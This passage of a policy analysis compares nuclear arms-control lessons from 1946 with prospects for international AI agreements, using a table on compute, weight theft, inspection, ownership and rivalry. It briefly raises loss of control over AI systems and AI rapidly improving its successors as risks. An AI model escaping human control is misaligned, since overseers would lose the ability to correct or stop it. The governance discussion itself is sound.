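Loss of control over AI could also give rivals a common interest that they lacked in 1946. A state that seized an enrichment plant might gain a weapon, but no government would benefit from an AI system that nobody could control. This common interest would help only if governments believed the danger was real. Several authors in Hatz's review stress that there is no agreement about AI's risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

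### Which lessons carry over

| Feature | Nuclear lesson | For AI | Where authors differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical input | Control scarce materials and large plants | Holds for the biggest training runs, but weakens as compute needs fall | How fast those needs are falling |
| Copying | Account for the material, and share output without technology | Reverses for stolen weights, weakens for output | How much distillation helps at the frontier |
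| Dangerous use | Set a limit that inspectors can measure | Weakens, because the limit needs constant revision | Whether checks on chips would be enough |
| Ownership | Joint plants last when partners profit | Weakens for leading companies, holds for those who cannot afford the frontier | Whether private ownership is an obstacle |
| Independent action | Guard against thieves and the host | Holds, but leaves out loss of control | How likely loss of control is |
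| Rivalry | Settle votes and the order of steps early | Holds | Whether a short technical lead makes agreement easier |

Of the features compared, rivalry between governments depends least on the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe thought equal strength might have made a bargain easier in 1946. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other. In 1946 many American officials expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. The leading AI developers have less to protect, because open models trail closed ones by several months. The open model that scored best on Epoch AI's cyber index came from a Chinese company, Z.ai.

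But a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI systems began to improve their successors very quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that this possibility could make governments fear any delay. The Epoch AI writer now thinks such an acceleration is less likely, though still possible, because progress in software seems to depend partly on ever-larger training runs. If the acceleration happened, the government that had to make the first concession would risk more than the Soviet Union or the United States did in 1946.
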